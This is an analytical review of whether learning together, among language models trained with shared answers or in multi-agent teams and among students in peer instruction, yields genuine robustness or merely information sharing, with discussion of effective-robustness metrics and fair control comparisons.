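Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, let eight copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, share their answers during this kind of training. In each round:

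1. Each model receives newly generated puzzles and writes eight answers to each.
2. It shares the puzzles, their solutions and its answers with the group.
3. It discards shared sets of answers that would give no training signal and draws a random sample from the rest.
4. It trains on these and on its own answers as if it had written all of them.

Every model trained on eight sets of answers per round. Over 2,000 rounds, the total reward was 562 without sharing and 1,093 (94% more) when each model wrote four sets and borrowed four. When each model wrote two and borrowed six, the total was 946, and the models' performance swung up and down.

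Models that borrowed half their answers wrote only half as many as the solo models, so their extra reward did not come from generating more text. But in this comparison, only the sharing models could discard uninformative sets. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being right. Then about 66% of eight-answer sets contain only wrong answers, so a solo model gets about 2.7 useful sets out of eight. A model with four sets of its own and four filtered ones gets about 5.3. A solo model allowed to filter would have to write about 24 sets to find eight useful ones. Sharing reduces the number of answers that must be generated for filtering because several learners can use the same ones, which is a benefit of information sharing.

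The reward total may also exaggerate the gain. Each model computes rewards for its whole training set, including the borrowed answers, and Amico and colleagues do not say whether the totals count only a model's own answers. If borrowed answers count, discarding sets with no correct answers would raise the total even if no model had improved.

A larger demonstration, run on thousands of volunteers' computers, avoided both problems. A separate judge gave each model new puzzles to solve alone, and models borrowed answers at random without filtering. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models that shared answers did significantly better than isolated ones, so the individual models had improved. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion weights, which were stronger to begin with, did about equally well with or without sharing. Neither test included a pooled-data control, in which a solo learner receives as many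 checked answers as the whole group produced.

Liu and colleagues studied exchange between different models. Their main pair consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specializes in mathematics, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is more general. Each model made five attempts at every problem and trained on them with GRPO. The researchers tried three kinds of exchange:

- **Answers.** Each model also trained on all of its partner's attempts.
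- **Rewards.** Each model trained only on its own attempts but judged them partly against the partner's success rate.
- **Rescues.** If all of a model's attempts failed and its partner had a correct answer, the model also learned to imitate that answer.

Sharing all the answers lowered average accuracy, much as training on a partner's experience often lowered performance in video games. When the models shared rewards but no text, both matched or exceeded solo training for most of the run. Adding random noise to the reward comparison instead of the partner's rewards made results worse, so the partner's success rates were themselves useful.

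Training with rescues worked best, improving the two models' scores on MATH by 17.9% and 25.3% over their starting points, compared with 16.9% and 21.5% for solo training. Each model took the test alone, so the gains didn't come from help during the test. However, each method was run only once, and the smaller difference, between 16.9% and 17.9%, could easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues call their comparison compute-matched because each model made the same number of attempts in every condition. But a model trained with rescues could also draw on its partner's five attempts and the checker's verdicts on them. A solo model with ten attempts per problem would be a fairer comparison. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, five more attempts would have a 41% chance of including a correct one. Rescues occurred on about 3% of problems in one batch, so the solo model might have needed only a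 moderate number of extra successes to match them.

Even if the gain remained in that comparison, it would not be evidence for robustness over information sharing, because the two models had different pretraining. Their successes differed most on hard problems. Training two copies of the same model together would show how much of the benefit depends on the partner's different knowledge.

Models can also learn something from a shared answer besides how to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found their largest gains, 10 to 30 points on several question sets, when Llama and Ministral models trained together. The scoring accepted only answers in a particular format, and several untrained models scored low under this rule, so the models may have learned the format from their partner's answers as well as the reasoning. Amico and colleagues saw the correct format spread through the group almost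 at once, so they dropped a separate reward for it. Copies of one model may even pass on traits through unrelated text, as in subliminal learning.

In another test, Liu and colleagues first trained both models alone, then trained each to imitate its partner's correct answers. The models scored 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than after solo training. The researchers attribute the difference between this result and that of rescues to timing and to the choice of problems on which a model imitates its partner. But the imitation stage also replaced reinforcement learning with a different training method and settings, so the result does not show that the models had to learn at the same time.

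### Training a team for one reward

Other methods give models different roles and reward the whole team for its final answer. *Coevolving with the Other You* (2024), an early example, claims more robust training, meaning that training is less likely to break down. This is different from generalizing better.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, carried out the most informative comparison. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights:

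- A generator answers, and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back for revision.
- Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- A planner instructs three workers, and another model writes the final answer from theirs.

The roles in a team either shared one set of trained weights or each had their own, which brought the number of combinations to 36. Zeng and colleagues also trained solo models with the same reinforcement-learning method, then gave them several ways to use extra computation. The table shows accuracy on mathematics for teams with separate weights.

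| Training and use | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Tokens per problem, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo model, one answer | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% | 2,900 |
| Solo model in both the generator and evaluator roles | 32.8% | 48.4% | 71.9% | not reported |
| Solo model, vote among three answers | 36.9% | 57.8% | 74.0% | 8,800 |
| Solo model, one answer with a higher length limit | 34.6% | 56.4% | 76.3% | 3,600 |
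| Generator and evaluator trained together | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% | 7,600 |
| Voters and aggregator trained together | 28.5% | 50.9% | 68.1% | 8,100 |

A generator and evaluator trained together scored about 8 points higher than one solo answer at every model size. At the largest size, a solo model that could write a longer answer did slightly better than the team with fewer than half as many tokens. At the middle size, the team did about as well as a vote among solo answers, using 7,500 tokens to the vote's 10,000.

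The length limit explains most of this. Each mathematics answer was limited to 5,120 tokens, which cut off many attempts before the model had finished. The evaluator learned to send these attempts back, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator. The generator had still learned something useful, because at 1.7 billion weights it clearly outperformed the solo model under the same retry rule, though it took more turns.

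At the smallest size, the team scored higher on mathematics than every solo alternative Zeng and colleagues tried. It led the vote by 2.6 points, or by 3.2 after correcting for the choice of the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model). But the team used about 14,100 tokens per problem, compared with 10,500 for the vote, so extra computation may account for some of that lead.

On programming problems, the generator and evaluator beat a solo model placed in both roles by 4.0 and 3.1 points at the two smaller sizes, but lost to it by 9.0 points at the largest. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the teams with a vote or a longer solo answer on these problems.

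The voting teams did worse. At 4 billion weights, a simple vote over three separate answers from a solo-trained model reached 74.0%, while voters and an aggregator trained together reached 68.1%. The individual voters were no better at solving problems either. Around the team's best checkpoint, they averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 60% for a solo-trained model after the same number of training steps. At the smallest model size, the figures were 21% and 29%.

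One possible cause of the voting team's shortfall is that a voter receives the team's reward even when its own answer is wrong. Zeng and colleagues tested this by rewarding each voter for its own answer, but the voters still ended up behind the solo model. Another problem was that the voters' shared weights took three update steps for each one the aggregator took. When the researchers merged those three steps into one, accuracy kept rising for longer and the team finished above a solo model that gave one answer. Poor settings therefore explain some of the shortfall, and uneven tuning can hide a benefit of joint training or create a false one.

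The results are also limited because Zeng and colleagues ran each combination once and did not match total tokens or optimizer steps during training. The models were small by current standards and solved each problem without tools. A team might gain more on a long task that calls for different skills.

### What a fair comparison changes

Comparisons that change only how models answer are easier to interpret, because the models' weights stay fixed. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gives a team and a single agent the same total number of model calls. Matching the number of attempts at a task instead would give a three-role team two or three times as many calls, since it can make two or three per action. An automatic search improves the written instructions for either the team or the single agent, and the team does not beat the single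 agent. Better instructions alone raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

Studies that do train the models leave different gaps in their solo comparisons.

| Study | What the solo model did not receive | Compared with independent votes? | Did the gain remain in one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramaniam and colleagues | As many answers, or several sets of weights | Yes, but with fewer answers | Mostly not, for one model trained on debate results |
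| Amico and colleagues | Filtered answers in the controlled test, or the group's full supply of them | No | Yes for Qwen2.5 in the larger demonstration, no for Qwen3 |
| Liu and colleagues | The partner's attempts and verdicts | No | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Exactly matched tokens and updates | Yes, on mathematics | No, for the voters |

Two claims hold up reasonably well. Models can reuse one another's checked answers, so each has to generate fewer of its own. A small generator and evaluator can also learn to revise answers together better than a solo model playing both roles. The claim that team training makes each member a better solver did not hold up for Zeng and colleagues' voters, and a vote or a longer answer matched most of the generator and evaluator's advantage on mathematics.

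The claim that interaction keeps models from overfitting to their own answers has not had a fair test. Subramaniam and colleagues' groups kept improving, and groups based on Mistral that had trained on MATH also did better on simpler word problems than baselines trained on those problems. But that transfer test had only 100 questions, and it again scored the debating group. To isolate the effect of interaction, a researcher could train two groups of three models on their own answers for five rounds, one with debate and one without, using the same number of answers, tokens and updates for each group. The researcher would have to select both groups' training examples with the same set of verified answers, so that debate could not help merely by producing more accurate labels. Each model would then take a new test alone, and each group would take it again by voting among the same number of independent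 answers.

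## Do people who learn in groups gain understanding or copy answers?

In peer instruction, a method used in many university lectures, students vote on the answer to a multiple-choice question, discuss the question with their neighbors, and vote again. More students usually choose the right answer in the second vote, either because they now understand the question or because they copied a neighbor who seemed to know.

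Copying is the simplest kind of information sharing, and so is coming to understand a concept through a neighbor's explanation a kind of information sharing, since the explanation contains knowledge the student lacked. The robustness explanation applies only if discussion helps students reason better with what they already know. Students in one course hear the same lectures, which resembles a same-data control, but they arrive with different knowledge and remember different things.

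### A new question on the same concept

Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, tested whether students were only copying. They studied 350 students in an introductory genetics course at the University of Colorado, using 16 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair tested the same concept with different stories, so a copied answer to one would not help with the other. For each pair, they proceeded as follows:

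1. Each student voted alone on one of the questions.
2. Students discussed it in groups of about three.
3. Each student voted on it again.
4. Each student answered the other question alone.

The teacher explained nothing and revealed no answers until the end. In *Peer Instruction*, Porter, Lee and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with 51 students of computer architecture and 45 of the theory of computation. A coin toss decided which question in each pair came first, so the teachers could not save the easier one for last. The scores below come from their breakdown of all three courses.

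| Students who answered correctly | Genetics | Architecture | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| After discussion | 68% | 73% | 59% |
| New question, all students | 73% | 65% | about 50% |
| New question, students right in both votes | 90% | 76% | 62% |
| New question, students wrong and then right | 77% | 68% | 53% |
| New question, students wrong in both votes | 44% | 40% | 28% |

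In all three courses, students who switched to the right answer did much better on the new question than those who were wrong in both votes. If the switchers had only copied the answer, the two groups should have done about equally badly. If we assume that some switchers understood the concept as well as the students who had been right all along, and the rest no better than those who were wrong twice, then about 72% of the switchers in genetics, 78% in architecture and 74% in theory must have understood it.

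Porter and colleagues get higher figures, 85% to 89%, by dividing the switchers' score by the score of the students who were right in both votes. But that ratio also counts answers the switchers might have got right without understanding. Both calculations can overstate the effect of discussion, because the switchers may have been closer to understanding the concept before the discussion.

The 44% in genetics is also higher than chance. Scheffer notes in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.* that students chose among four answers, so guessing would give about 25%. Smith and colleagues speculated that some students had made sense of the concept during the discussion but could not apply it until they saw a new question. Just thinking about the concept a second time might also have helped those students.

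In the theory course, the class as a whole gained almost nothing on the new question. Even students who had been right in both votes often got it wrong, so the two questions in a pair probably had less in common than the teachers intended. A new question tests understanding only if someone who understands the concept would get both right.

### How many groups already contain a solver?

Smith and colleagues also concluded that discussion helps when nobody in the group first knows the answer. To judge that claim, we need to know how often a group contains somebody who does. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon supplied the calculation in 1955, in a model that Hoppe (1962) explains and tests in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. If one person solves a problem with probability p, then n people working apart include at least one solver with probability

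$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that 20% of people can solve a problem alone. If three people work separately, as what psychologists call a nominal group, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A real group of three has to succeed more often than that before its success is evidence that interaction helped. If it succeeds 49% of the time, the group may only have adopted the answer of a member who would have found it alone, and if it succeeds less often, interaction probably made the group do worse.

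The calculation must use a separate p for each problem. If 40% of people can solve half the problems and nobody can solve the other half, the average is still 20%, but only 39% of nominal groups of three would succeed.

In the genetics course, where 52% of students were right at first, about 89% of randomly formed groups of three would include someone with the right answer, so the rise to 68% after discussion could have come entirely from students passing on right answers. Hard questions are more informative because fewer groups have a right answer to pass on. If only 20% of students are right at first, 51% of groups have none, so copying from a correct member could raise the class to 49% at most.

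Inside Higher Ed reported that most discussion groups would have included nobody who was right at first. For random groups of three, that is possible only on questions that fewer than about 21% of students initially got right. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (2011), a follow-up by members of the same team, reports that groups in which nobody was right at first improved markedly on the more difficult questions, both after discussion and on the new question.

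Information sharing can explain that improvement, even though copying a right answer can't. If one student can rule out two of the four answers and her partner can rule out a third, they can find the right answer together, although each might have guessed wrong alone. One student surveyed by Porter and colleagues wrote that "each person might know different pieces of the answer".

In laboratory studies, people working in groups have often done no better than nominal groups, which pool the results of people working alone. Hoppe had groups of two and three memorize nonsense words, and they recalled about as many as the model predicted. On a difficult puzzle, groups of three solved about as many as predicted, but pairs did much worse, apparently because one person dominated regardless of ability.

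Fiore and Schooler (2001), in *Convergent or Divergent Problem Space Search*, compared real groups of three or four with nominal groups of the same sizes. The difference depended on the task:

| Task | Real groups | Nominal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams solved, first experiment | 91% | 82% |
| Anagrams solved, second experiment | 84% | 90% |
| Uses listed for a common object | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Ideas for increasing tourism | 17.5 | 26.7 |
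| Words made from a set of letters | 26.8 | 40.2 |
| Word-association problems solved | 43% | 53% |

Neither difference on the anagrams was statistically significant, but the real groups did significantly worse on the other four tasks. Fiore and Schooler suspect that conversation keeps everyone on the same line of thought, so the group explores fewer possibilities. Similarly, neural networks that match each other's predictions too closely lose useful differences.

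Averaging can also make a group look better than it is. Hoppe describes a 1924 experiment in which Kate Gordon asked people to rank weights by heaviness. Individual rankings correlated with the true order at 0.41 on average, while the averages of 50 people's rankings reached 0.94. In 1932 J. R. Stroop had one person rank the weights as many times as Gordon's groups had members, and the averages of those rankings were about as accurate. The improvement came from averaging more judgments and did not require more people.

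Groups do much better than individuals on some reasoning problems. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007) used the Wason selection task, in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 50% in groups. It would take eight people working alone to have at least an even chance that one of them would solve it, so smaller groups that reach 50% must gain something from interaction. People learned as much from competitive auctions as from group discussion, and the benefit carried over to new reasoning problems. The researchers credit feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information, so even this gain can be explained without robustness.

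### Do students follow the more confident partner?

A student who doesn't know which answer is right may adopt the answer of whoever seems surer. Confident students are right more often, so copying them would raise scores even if nobody listened to anyone's reasons. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, tested this in six psychology and educational psychology classes, with 208 students and 86 questions. Students answered each question alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, then discussed it with a neighbor, answered again and rated their confidence again.

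Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. If each pair had always adopted the more confident partner's original answer, accuracy would have been 69%. When partners disagreed, their final answers matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time. Students who were wrong changed to the right answer in 42% of disagreements, while students who were right changed to a wrong one in 21%.

Tullis and Goldstone also modeled how likely students were to keep their answer when their partner disagreed. The odds rose by a factor of 1.25 for each extra point of the student's own confidence and by 1.19 for each point lower the partner's confidence was. They were 4.48 times as high when the student was right, about the same increase as from seven extra points of the student's own confidence. According to the model, when both partners have average confidence, students keep a wrong answer about 46% of the time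 and a right one about 79% of the time.

The researchers think discussion helps students see which answer makes sense, because they have to explain their reasons and notice gaps in them. But the confidence ratings may not capture everything that makes a partner persuasive. Students in four of the six classes didn't have to tell their partners how confident they were, and a student may know which neighbor usually gets good grades. Following that neighbor would also make right answers more persuasive than the ratings predict. The study didn't include a new question after the discussion, so it can't show how many students who switched understood their new answer.

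The pairs also did worse than nominal pairs, which would have scored 80% by choosing the right answer whenever either partner had it at first. Tullis and Goldstone point out that having the right answer may not be enough, since a student who guessed it can't give a good argument for it. The Lorge–Solomon formula predicts 88% from the average score of 65%, but it holds only if partners' answers are independent, and neighbors in these classes gave the same answer more often than chance would produce.

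Students may also choose an answer because it is popular. *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?* (2010) found that students who saw a bar graph of the class's votes were 30% more likely to switch from a less common answer to the most common one. Smith et al. and Porter et al. avoided this problem by hiding the class results until students had answered the new question.

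### Practice, time and explanation

Students might also do better on a new question because they have practiced the concept or had more time to think about it. Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73* points out that the 2009 experiment had no control group that skipped the discussion. Without one, we can't tell how much of the rise from 52% to 73% came from seeing the same concept twice.

The 2011 follow-up compared discussion with an explanation from the teacher. It covered 150 students in a genetics course for biology majors, who used three procedures between the first vote and the new question:

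- **Discussion.** Students talked with their neighbors and voted again, and the teacher then announced the right answer without explaining it.
- **Explanation.** The teacher asked students for their reasons, explained the solution and took questions.
- **Both.** Students talked and voted again before the teacher's explanation.

The researchers assigned question pairs to the procedures at random. They measured each student's gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as half. Discussion alone and explanation alone produced similar gains. Doing both produced about twice the gain of explanation alone. The same was true for 62 students in a course for nonmajors, where the researchers did not test discussion alone. The strongest students in both courses gained least from explanation alone.

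Doing both also took longer, an average of 4 minutes 42 seconds among the majors, compared with 2 minutes 54 seconds for discussion and 1 minute 54 seconds for explanation. The researchers doubt that the extra time accounts for the difference, because students usually drift off topic after two or three minutes of discussion. They also cite a physics experiment by Nathaniel Lasry and colleagues, in which students spent a minute discussing a question, reflecting on it in silence or looking at a cartoon before they voted again. Scores rose most after discussion. This is evidence that time alone does not account for the gains, but it does not rule out copying, because the students voted on the same question again.

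All three procedures in the follow-up gave students some form of help, so the experiment can't measure the effect of practice alone. Each procedure also covered only five to nine question pairs in a course, and the particular questions may have affected the comparison.

For a fair comparison, students working alone need something useful to do while others discuss. *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* (Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2018) compared discussion with self-explanation, in which students explain the material to themselves, among 317 first-year medical students in Leiden. In each of two seminars, students answered two questions about resistance in blood vessels and airways, or similar systems, and two about compliance, which is how easily such structures stretch. They then worked on one of the two concepts, either in randomly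 chosen pairs or silently with a summary sheet, and answered the same questions again alone.

Out of 2 points, the average score rose from 0.77 to 1.04 after discussion and from 0.70 to 0.86 after self-explanation. Discussion therefore added 0.27 points, compared with 0.16 for self-explanation, and the difference was statistically significant but small. The results for students who were wrong at first show where most of the help came from:

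| What the student did next | Changed to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Talked with a partner who was right | 63% |
| Talked with a partner who was wrong | 19% |
| Explained the material silently | 22% |

Having a partner who had answered wrongly helped no more than having no partner, as the information-sharing explanation predicts. Pairing was random, so stronger students were unlikely to have ended up with better partners. Both partners were right afterwards in 14% of pairs that had given the same wrong answer and 18% of pairs that had given different wrong answers, so having different mistakes helped only slightly more, if at all.

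This result weakens the 2009 claim about groups in which nobody knew the answer. The experiments differ in that Smith and colleagues studied groups of about three, saw the effect on difficult questions and also tested students on a new question. But they had no comparison group of students who worked alone. The 22% who corrected themselves silently in Leiden show that a group can start with no right answers and still improve for reasons unrelated to discussion.

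Versteeg and colleagues then gave everyone new questions about both concepts. On questions similar to the originals, the average scores were 0.95 after discussion and 0.89 after self-explanation. On questions set in unfamiliar contexts, they were 0.80 and 0.82. Neither difference was significant, so the advantage of discussion on the original questions did not clearly carry over to new ones. Across both methods, students did better on the concept they had worked on than on the other. Initial practice can't explain this difference, because they had first answered questions about both concepts, but answering one set a second time might have helped.

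### Partners who see different features

In ordinary conversation, partners can exchange answers, reasons and hints about their confidence. Zhu, Gibson and Rogers (2011), in *Co-Training as a Human Collaboration Policy*, let partners exchange only labels. They adapted co-training, a method in which two classifiers with different views of the same items label examples for each other.

Pairs of students sorted 80 striped patterns into two categories. The patterns formed four clusters that differed in stripe width and tilt:

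| Cluster | Stripe width | Tilt | Label given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide | Medium | A |
| 2 | Narrow | Medium | None |
| 3 | Medium | Steep | B |
| 4 | Medium | Shallow | None |

The students received one labeled pattern in category A and one in category B. In the co-training condition, one partner saw only differences in width and the other only differences in tilt. The partners sat in separate rooms. In each round, each partner labeled the pattern they were surest about, then saw the other's choice once both had finished.

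Clusters 3 and 4 look the same to the partner who sees only width, so that partner is sure cluster 4 belongs in B. Clusters 1 and 2 look the same to the partner who sees only tilt, so that partner is sure cluster 2 belongs in A. Each partner is sure about the cluster that the other finds confusing. If they exchange labels, they should end up putting the wide and narrow stripes in A and the steep and shallow tilts in B, which Zhu and colleagues call the "cross" pattern. People who see both features usually divide the patterns with a single straight boundary instead.

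Zhu and colleagues compared these pairs with two groups who saw both features: pairs who could talk freely and students who worked alone. They also repeated the task with colored squares that varied in brightness and saturation, which people find hard to judge separately. The table shows how often each arrangement produced the cross.

| Condition | Striped patterns | Colored squares |
|---|---|---|
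| Separate features, labels only | 80% | 68% |
| Both features, free discussion | 5% | 0% |
| Both features, alone | 7% | 0% |

Every condition started with the same two labels, and the co-training pairs had no features that the other participants lacked. The exchange therefore changed which rule people chose from the same data, which is a change in the pair's inductive bias. The results of free discussion did not differ significantly from those of students working alone. Within a co-training pair, though, each partner's labels conveyed information about a feature the other could not see. In a pilot test, students who saw one feature and two labels could not learn the cross without a partner, but students given four labels learned it easily.

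The pairs' bias toward the cross was different but not necessarily better. The two starting labels fit a straight boundary equally well, so nothing in the data made the cross the right answer. When Zhu and colleagues spread the unlabeled patterns evenly over a grid, so that the two features often suggested conflicting labels, none of 24 pairs produced the cross. The experiments also don't show whether the effect required two people. A single student who saw the widths and the tilts at separate times, and each time labeled the patterns they were surest of, might also have reached the cross.

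## What must a study show before a gain counts as robustness?

The students who sorted striped patterns into a cross had changed their inductive bias, but the task had no right answer, so nobody could tell whether the change was an improvement. To support a claim of robustness, a study needs a test that distinguishes a better bias from one that is merely different.

The learner should take that test alone, as the genetics students did when they answered the matched new questions. For a codistilled pair, the researcher scores each member separately and reports the average.

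The test should also include a distribution shift, such as the museum's winter photographs. The definition doesn't strictly require one, because a better bias can also raise ordinary accuracy, but we can't detect the water rule with ordinary photographs.

### Accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts

A classifier that does well on winter photographs may simply be a better classifier all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. One falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher under shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses five. To separate the two qualities, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

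$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy under shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy that standard models usually reach at that level of ordinary accuracy. If β were 70% for the first model and 80% for the second (invented values), their effective robustness would be +5 and −4 points.

To find β, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet classifiers against each other and fitted a line. They used log-odds instead of percentages, so that

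$$\beta(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b)}},\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

with w and b taken from the fit. On ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the line fitted almost perfectly. Most of the methods that engineers had proposed for making classifiers robust left them on or near it.

Effective robustness can rise even when a model's accuracy on shifted data falls. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes that accuracy. A useful method has to improve both measures. For example, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test built from nearly identical video frames, but in one common network design this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

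Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. Averaging the predictions of four separately trained networks raised accuracy under shift, but only by as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicted. Ensembles and single networks fell on almost the same line, and mixing networks of different designs did not lift the ensembles above it. A single wider network could match an ensemble of four smaller ones on ordinary and shifted images, and most of its improvements came on the same images as the ensemble's.

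The networks in those ensembles exchanged no information during training, so the result isn't evidence of what exchange can do for an individual learner. But it applies to any study that tests only a pair's averaged prediction, because that average is an ensemble. Such a study should compare the pair with a larger single network.

Later studies have found a similar pattern in other settings. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image classifiers lost less accuracy as conditions changed, but their higher accuracy under ordinary conditions explained the advantage. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. The models pretrained on real tables did best under shift, but they lost about as much accuracy as those pretrained on artificial tables, so their lead seems to come from being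 more accurate before the shift.

The robustness explanation can be correct even when effective robustness is zero. Exchange may give a learner a better bias, so that it generalizes better from the same information. If it then improves on summer and winter photographs in the usual proportion, its effective robustness is still zero, because effective robustness measures only whether the learner has a special advantage when conditions change.

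### When the line misleads

The line is only as informative as the test sets used to draw it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to detect collapsed lungs in chest images. Many patients in its training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier used the tube as a cue. If the tube still accompanied the disease in a new test set, a classifier that relied on it more heavily might do better on both the original and new test sets.

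Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, work out which shifts can expose such a shortcut. Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher accuracy under shift too, but this trend disappears when the shift meets their conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the trend, which suggests that those datasets don't test reliance on misleading cues. A winter set full of ducks on open water would be a poor test of the museum's water rule, even if the light and snow made it look very different.

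An average can also hide the failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) searched shifted test sets for coherent groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A study of exchange could report herons in fields separately from other winter birds, as long as the researcher chooses the groups before seeing any results.

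Label errors can also break the trend. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025), noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. If solo learners don't follow a clear trend, there is no reliable β to subtract, so a study should report the raw accuracies.

### Extra data can produce robustness too

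Among the methods that Taori and colleagues examined, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness across several natural shifts, but not reliably. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount, because when they trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

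The clearest case is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions and does unusually well under distribution shift. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered several possible causes, including the captions, the training objective and the number of images. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and, as a same-data control, trained one network on the captions and another on category labels using identical images. The captions brought no extra robustness. The variety of CLIP's training images explained nearly all of its robustness.

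*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows how directly training data can affect test scores. The researchers trained a CLIP model on 57 million images from which they had removed drawings, paintings and similar pictures as thoroughly as they could. It averaged 22.0% on tests made up mostly of such pictures. When they replaced 13 million of the training photographs with drawings and paintings, the average rose to 40.5%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed (36.9% and 37.3%). Anyone who saw only the test scores, and not the training data, might have concluded that the second model had a much better inductive bias.

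Varied data also makes effective robustness harder to calculate, because it is no longer obvious which test is the ordinary one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when the ordinary test came from the other group's dataset, because that test understated how good the group was on its own kind of image.

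Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once:

$$\beta(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_x\text{logit}(x)+w_y\text{logit}(y)+b)}}$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests. For models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, average effective robustness was 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only baseline and zero with both tests as baselines. Varied data may still raise accuracy under shift; Shi and colleagues deny only that it does so by more than the two ordinary scores predict.

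The same difficulty arises whenever two partners train on different kinds of data. If one bird classifier learns from a pond collection and the other from a farmland collection, the researcher should measure ordinary accuracy on both collections.

*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, published in December 2025, shows what can happen with real parties. It used two pairs of medical collections: MRI scans from two Dutch hospitals (185 and 68 patients) and frames from two sets of endoscope videos (1,000 and 612 images). Networks had to outline part of the bowel or a polyp. The researchers compared each party's solo network with several ways of combining knowledge:

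- **Ensemble.** They averaged the predictions of the two finished networks.
- **Stitching.** They trained small layers to translate one network's internal features into the other's, then averaged the features partway through.
- **Federated learning.** The parties trained at the same time and repeatedly averaged their weights.
- **Pooled data.** One network trained on both collections.

On a party's own test images, most of these methods did about as well as the solo network. The exception was the ensemble, where the weaker network's predictions lowered the score for the party with the larger collection. Stitching recovered much of that loss. The large gains came on the other party's images. On images from the larger polyp collection, a network trained only on the smaller collection scored about 0.15 lower than one trained on the larger, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct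 outline. With the collections swapped, the gap was about 0.03. Pooling the data or using federated learning generally gave good results on both collections.

The study describes these gains as robustness to shifts in the data, which is accurate for a hospital that receives unfamiliar scans. But information sharing could explain the entire improvement, because the combined networks had already learned, directly or through a partner, from the kind of image used in the shifted test. None of the comparisons combined two networks trained on the same collection, and none used a third hospital's scans.

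### When the task needs a partner

Some learners can't be tested alone. A program that plays a cooperative game needs a partner, and it may develop conventions with its training partner that fail with any other. For these learners, replacing the partner with an unfamiliar one is the equivalent of removing it.

Researchers usually train several pairs separately, then mix their members. Let XP(i, j) be the average score when a player from run i plays with one from run j, counting both ways of assigning the roles. With S runs, the cost of changing partners is

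$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_i XP(i,i)-\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}XP(i,j)$$

In *OvercookedV2* (2025), which uses a cooperative cooking game, pairs that had trained together averaged 163 points in one kitchen. When players switched partners, some of the new pairs still did well, but many scored low and a few failed completely. A small gap between scores with training partners and scores with new partners is not enough to show robustness, because players that are equally bad with everyone also have a small gap. As with effective robustness, a study must report the score along with the gap.

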